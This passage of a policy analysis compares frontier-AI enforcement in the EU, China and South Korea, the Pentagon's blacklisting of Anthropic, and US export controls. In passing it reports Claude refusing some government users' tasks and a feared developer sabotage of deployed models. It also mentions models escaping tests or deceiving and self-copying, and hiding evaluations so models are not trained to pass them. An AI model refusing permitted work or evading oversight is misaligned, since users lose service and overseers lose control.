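CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. SB 53 applies only to risks of mass casualties or very large property damage, while the EU rules have no such minimum. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU rules cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

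The Act is less exact about how safe a model must be. Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how far.

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The extra time matters little for frontier models, which rarely stay on sale that long.

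### The code of practice

A voluntary code describes in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under that framework. It also promises to report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer still sets its own risk levels, as under SB 53, but the AI Office can decide they are too lax to satisfy the Act. California's attorney general can check only whether a company followed the rules it chose.

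The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas in California it would be reportable only once it led to death or injury.

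According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the code into account, but the Act doesn't specify whether that lowers the fine. A company that signed and tried to comply could reasonably hope for leniency, while one that knowingly broke its commitments might look worse than one that never made them.

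| Position on the code | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed all three chapters | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the Commission's list | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others |

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing the code, so it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. xAI has to do the same on transparency and copyright. The code is voluntary, but unlike with the White House accord, a company that rejects it still has the underlying duties.

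### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but it describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. If talks fail, it can move through a series of stronger measures.

The European Commission can start by requesting documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined. The Commission used this power within weeks. More than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.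 The topics included security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives.

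The European Commission can demand far more access than private testers usually get. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lists source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they tested, which makes it harder for the company to train the next version to pass. In principle, the Commission can examine the model's internals if it has staff with the skills to do so.

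The European Commission can also require developers to make changes. *Article 93*, in the Commission's edition, lets it tell a developer to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, but the clause doesn't mention the safety duties in Article 55. To demand a safety fix, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If a developer offers to reduce a risk during talks, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This is one of the few ways a voluntary promise about a frontier model can become an order without a lawsuit.

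The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but refusing one can lead to a fine. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission demands a safety fix but not before it demands a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

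The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. Its procedural rules let it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. The rules set no minimum notice for such an order. This is the fastest power in the European system and the most useful against a model that is about to be released. It may also be the easiest to challenge, because the Commission created it in its own procedural rules and the articles on its powers over these models don't mention emergency orders.

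Finally, the Commission can impose a fine. The AI Office and the rest of the Commission therefore closely resemble the single agency in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. They can talk to a developer, demand documents, test its model, require a fix, fine the developer and have the model withdrawn from the market, so a developer that resists at one stage knows that the same authority controls the next.

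### What the maximum fine amounts to

The limit is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition. The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

That is about eleven days of turnover. If we treat a euro and a dollar as equal, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is about 26 minutes of the same company's turnover. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of their turnover would be less. A startup with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15 percent of it.

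A fine based on the previous year's turnover is also a smaller share of current sales when a company is growing fast. If the developer's sales had doubled by the time the Commission acted, but the fine was still based on the previous year's turnover, €600 million would be only 1.5 percent of current sales.

A fine of this size would still not deter the developer in the earlier example, because its expected cost was about 99 million and skipping the test gained 200 million. Withdrawal could add to the cost, but only in Europe. If a quarter of the developer's profit comes from the EU, six months off the European market would cost 300 million, which adds an expected 60 million at the same 20 percent chance of being caught and punished. The total of 159 million is still below the gain, but the breach would become unprofitable if that chance rose to only about 25 percent. The power to inspect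 a model may therefore matter as much as the size of the fine, since it makes a skipped test easier to find.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet. In early December 2026 it told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

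### The research exemption

The largest legal gap is the period before a model's release. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model that is not yet on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they market them.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, never sells it, and uses it internally for a year to write code and run experiments. Most of the Act's duties might not apply to the model, even though it could be more dangerous than any on the market.

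There are arguments for a narrower reading of the exemption. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of a systemic-risk model, and that word would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. Developers also have to notify the Commission about models they are still building. The exemption covers work before a model reaches the market, so a company can't easily use it for experiments on a model it already sells.

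The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This definition fits a planned pilot in a hospital much better than an accidental escape, in which a model gets out of a test and reaches the internet.

I think the most defensible reading is that once a company has put a model on the market, the Commission can review how the company handled risks during development. It would have much more trouble doing this for a model that never leaves the company. Lawyers disagree about this. Constantin reports the view that the exemption covers testing, while Stanciuc relays the opposing argument that an incident could show that a company failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may provide the first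 answer.

On this point California's weaker law is clearer than Europe's, because SB 53 expressly covers internal use.

### Staff, procedure and politics

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That is about one compliance specialist for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

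Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, because a full evaluation of one frontier model would probably reveal more about catastrophic risk than another round of letters to thirty companies. But the Office may instead spend its first years reading documents, because it has more lawyers than people who can test a model.

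Developers also have substantial rights before the Commission can fine them:

1. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings.
2. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
3. It receives the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file without redactions.
4. The Commission decides, and the company can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

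The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

These rights protect a company from a mistaken or political decision, but they slow enforcement. Christoph compares the new powers with those under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, yet none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

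Political pressure may cause further delay. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of severe consequences, Soares reports. Most developers of the most advanced models sold in Europe are American, so almost any large fine under the AI Act could become a trade dispute. Researchers and civil-society groups, by contrast, argued in a letter to the Commission that nobody would take the rules seriously unless it used penalties in appropriate cases.

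In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, though news reports sometimes call it a delay of the AI Act.

### China's review before launch

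Chinese law comes much closer to a licence. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. The process usually takes months:

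1. The company tests its own training data, model and filters, and writes a security assessment.
2. The regulator's provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service.
3. The national office reviews the case and makes the final decision.
4. The service receives a filing number, which it has to display to users.

An app that only connects to a model already on the list can go through a shorter local registration.

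A company can't lawfully launch until the Chinese regulator accepts its filing, so the translation "filing" is misleading because it suggests that submitting a form is enough. The system also handles far more cases than any Western testing body. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and just over 600 by November 2025. Many of these are specialised assistants, so the count is much larger than the number of Chinese frontier models.

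A technical standard from 2024, which later became a national standard, gives the assessment unusually precise pass marks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to a range of test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
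| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. It includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, so the model has to give acceptable answers to some of them.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that undermines state power, harms the national image or promotes terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services such as medical advice. The list does not explicitly include help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The 2024 text urged companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it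 set no test or pass mark for these behaviors.

The pass marks are also better suited to moderating content than to preventing catastrophes. A model can fail 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but if one in ten requests for help making a nerve agent succeeded, the filter would be almost useless, because an attacker could keep asking.

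The review could still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Because of it, China already has officials who are used to testing models, a list of the companies responsible for them and a procedure that can delay a launch. The regulator could add serious tests for biology and cybersecurity without needing a new institution to enforce them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control at some length, but it is guidance that developers are not required to follow.

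China has a similar research exemption. Its 2023 rules don't cover companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing it. The rules also do little about models whose weights foreigners can download, which include several of the best Chinese models.

China's regulator can warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service, and it can impose heavier penalties under the country's cybersecurity and data laws. A company can formally appeal an administrative decision, but Chinese courts have much less independence from the government than the EU's court does. That makes the system quicker and more forceful, but it gives a developer little protection if officials reject a safe model for political reasons.

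### South Korea's light statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or deals with labelling and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending. Its frontier duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria for advanced technology and serious effects on people. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

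The threshold is ten times the EU's and about the same as California's, but the further criteria reduce the number of models covered. When the Act took effect, officials said no Korean model met the definition, so the frontier duties were aimed at future models and perhaps a few foreign ones. Large foreign companies, including those with at least a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

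The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that in roughly half a minute. If a company breaks the frontier duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only for disobeying that order.

The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so companies should face no fines before late January 2027. During that period it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. Korean companies had complained that they didn't have enough time to prepare, and startups feared that the rules would hold them back. A grace period is a reasonable response to the complaint about time, but the low fine is harder to justify for frontier models because it will stay low after the grace period ends.

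The Act may have more practical force over Korean developers than over foreign ones. The government supplies advanced chips and funding to selected Korean companies, which gives them good reason not to ignore the ministry that helps run the programme. OpenAI and Google have less to lose, although neither would want a public order from the government of an important market.

### The six answers

| Question | European Union | China | South Korea |
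| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it bind, and by what act? | By statute, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The main safety duties start with systemic-risk models | By regulation, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | By statute, developers of very large systems that meet further criteria |
| How exact is the duty? | Loose on the level of safety, with more detail in the code | Very exact on content, with numerical pass marks. Loose on catastrophic risk | Exact on the computing threshold, loose on how much risk is acceptable |
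| Who can see a breach? | The AI Office can demand documents and deep access to a model. Staff can report violations to it | The regulator tests the service before launch. Internal models are much harder to see | The ministry receives reports and can investigate |
| Who can act, and with what? | The Commission can require changes, withdraw a model or fine up to 3% of turnover | The regulator can refuse a launch or suspend a service | The ministry can order a correction and fine a company about $20,000 for refusing |
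| How fast? | An emergency order could be quick. A fine may take years | A launch waits until the regulator accepts it | No fines for at least the first year |
| Who can change or review the rule? | EU legislators can amend the Act, and the EU's court can review fines in full | The regulator and other agencies can change the rules, with weak review by courts | Parliament can amend the Act, the government can change the threshold by decree, and courts can review fines |

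## Military procurement bans and emergency production powers

The US has no statute like the EU's AI Act, but its government buys a great deal of technology and can refuse to buy from a developer that displeases it. In March 2026 the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two security laws. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence. The dispute was over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude, for which the department wanted fewer safety restrictions.

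### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

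In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

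Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The government then acted within a week:

- On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with a post forbidding any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.
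- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received it the next day.
- On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by September 1.

Negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

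### Two statutes with different tests

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out its terms.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct is a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
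| What that party might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the official must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| What the official may exclude | The supplier's products from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | The supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
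| Notice | To committees of Congress, with the alternatives considered | To the supplier beforehand, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to file two cases because the second law allows only one court to hear a challenge. It filed both on March 9.

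### The ruling in San Francisco

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the two posts and the section 3252 designation, and on August 27 she held that the government had acted unlawfully. Anthropic lost only some claims against particular agencies and its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, bargaining stubbornly or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

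Lin also examined the technical case for the designation. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what military users type. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

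The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the records contained no discussion of alternatives. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public and by giving the company no chance to respond first. She relied partly on Hegseth's own words, including his complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance". She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The two positions are easier to reconcile than she suggested, since a military that depends on a product has good reason to worry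 about restrictions on its use. But that worry is about losing access to Claude, and doesn't explain suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

### The ruling in Washington

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it heard the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25, they upheld the exclusion 2–1.

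Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as meaning to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that can stop it from doing what a user asks. On the majority's reading, those restrictions are enough to create a risk of manipulation, whatever the company's reasons for them.

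The majority also cited times Claude had refused tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. These incidents look less serious in Lin's account. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the government version and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the overseas use in a comment to a software vendor, but Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

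Katsas had a better reply to the argument that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. At the May hearing, he observed that the military would need a very different model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Testing the current Claude therefore can't show what Anthropic will build into the next one.

On the constitutional claims, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also held that prompt notice and a later chance to object were sufficient. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider but appears to have received an answer only around June 4, three months after the exclusion began, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department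 of War*. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor prepared to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

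The statute's text partly supports each side. "Any person" is much broader than "adversary", and "maliciously" applies to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that Congress did not mean to require malice for the others. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often read such a general phrase as covering only similar acts. Henderson's concern about the consequences is serious, because software licences routinely limit what customers may do.

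On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on November 20.

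### What Anthropic could still sell

The government's four measures differed greatly in reach, and only the exclusion under section 4713 has survived in court so far.

| Measure | Whom it cut off from Anthropic | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post | Every federal agency, after a phase-out of up to six months | Blocked in March. In August, Lin held that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
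| Hegseth's post | Any company with military business, even for unrelated work | Blocked in March, held unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national-security systems | Blocked in March, held unlawful in August |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors working for it | Upheld in September, with a request for rehearing pending |

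The ban in Hegseth's post could have done the most damage. It would have forced a cloud company with a Pentagon contract to choose between the military and Anthropic, even if the company used Claude only to answer shoppers' questions. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. But for almost a month companies had to decide whether to risk ignoring it, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

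After the March ruling, the administration let government employees and contractors use Claude again, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the exclusion under section 4713 still prevented contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported in April. Anthropic could still sell to civilian agencies, private customers and defence contractors for their other work. By April, Lin notes, even the Pentagon's National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, so the removal was apparently unfinished after the original 180 days.

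Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and estimated its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times as large. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from deterring Anthropic's other customers.

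That estimate was a forecast by a company seeking a court order, and the order kept most of the measures from taking full effect. But one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

Contractors may also avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a small contractor, stopping may be cheaper than proving that no employee used Claude on a Pentagon project.

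### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with democratic control. Voters elect, and can remove, the president and the members of Congress who decide what the military may lawfully do, but they did not elect Amodei. Delay is another concern. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which a commander under attack may not have time to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

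Anthropic argues that a lawful action can still be dangerous to ask of a particular AI model. The developer has tested its model and knows some of the ways it fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may break. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's wider warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

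The argument about democratic control justifies buying a different model, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It may also justify keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work, since a restriction could cause the same trouble there. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already limit subcontracts above $45,000 with suspended or debarred firms. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription might qualify, so the Pentagon had some reason to want limits beyond those rules. It's much harder to see how national security required a ban on unrelated private business.

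The exclusion did not make Anthropic change its terms. The threat was easier for the Pentagon to carry out because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. A purchasing ban works best against a company that depends on government money and has willing competitors. The government loses much more when the excluded product is clearly the best, which may explain why officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April while defending the exclusion in court.

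### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply the government, which a purchasing ban can't do. Under the Act's priority power, the president may require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. The company isn't liable for damages if this makes it late on another contract. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to press General Motors to make ventilators.

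The Pentagon could probably have used this power to get ahead of Anthropic's commercial customers, for instance by making the company reserve computing capacity for military users. It is much less certain that the Pentagon could also have removed the two restrictions. The rules for priority orders normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were regular terms, since every version of its military policy had contained them. The government could have replied that the Commerce Department may override these grounds for rejection, and that they don't appear in the Act itself.

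A great deal would depend on whether the restriction was in the contract or in the model's training. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. An order to supply the same model without those clauses would therefore require no new engineering. If Claude refused a task because of its training, Anthropic would have to build a different model to comply. The company could then object that it doesn't sell such a product, and perhaps that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects. No court has decided these questions, because the Pentagon does not appear to have carried out the threat.

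The Act also gives the president a broad power to gather information, including through reports, subpoenas and inspections. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans and how they protected the work against theft;
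- who owned the model weights and how the company secured them;
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule, ending the requirement after less than fifteen months.

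While the order lasted, federal officials could demand test results that developers otherwise shared only by agreement. But the order didn't require a minimum level of safety, and a developer with alarming results could report them and release the model anyway. Critics also doubted that Congress had meant a law about industrial supplies to support continuing oversight of AI. The power to demand reports comes from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the requirement without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

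None of these powers took Claude away from the general public, unlike the export-control order that forced two Anthropic models offline in June.

### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? An exclusion binds the agency and its contractors, by a written finding that needs no consent from the developer. The Defense Production Act can bind the developer directly, by a government order.
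2. How exact is the duty? Fairly exact about which products must go. The test for a supply-chain risk is so loose that two courts read similar statutory language in opposite ways.
3. Who can see a breach? The Pentagon can search its own systems but has to rely largely on contractors to find Claude in theirs. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can demand a company's records.
4. Who can act, and with what? The Pentagon can end contracts and shut a developer out of defence work. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can seek a court order or prosecute a refusal.
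5. How fast? Agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the formal exclusion took effect within a week. Anthropic waited almost a month for its first court order and about six months for the main rulings.
6. Who can change or review the rule? The defense secretary can withdraw an exclusion. Courts can overturn one, although they give the government more deference on national security. Congress can amend all three laws, and most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it.

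## Export-control orders that take a model offline

An export-control order can cut off a developer's ordinary customers as well as its government ones. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and within hours the company had switched both off for every customer. This is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a frontier developer to withdraw a model worldwide. It is unclear whether the order was lawful, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

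### How export control works

Export controls limit what may leave a country and who may receive it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that could also have military uses. Most exports don't need a licence. A company needs one only if a restriction covers its product, its customer or the customer's purpose.

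Some restrictions apply to sensitive products on a BIS list, which gives each product a code and technical limits so that an exporter can look up whether a particular chip needs a licence for a particular country. Others depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a company needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows the item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. BIS reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial".

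Under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an engineer who is a French citizen without permanent US residence, the law treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export". Export rules can therefore affect whom a company hires.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually extends its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain product. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a public rule.

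### From chips to models

Until June 2026, export control affected AI almost entirely through hardware. The main rules, from October 2022, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Commerce tightened them a year later. Commerce also used letters to close gaps, including one in April 2025 that covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result.

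The Biden administration extended the list to models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open ones. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the listing for model weights is not currently enforced. A developer checking the list in early June 2026 would therefore have found no enforced control on its models.

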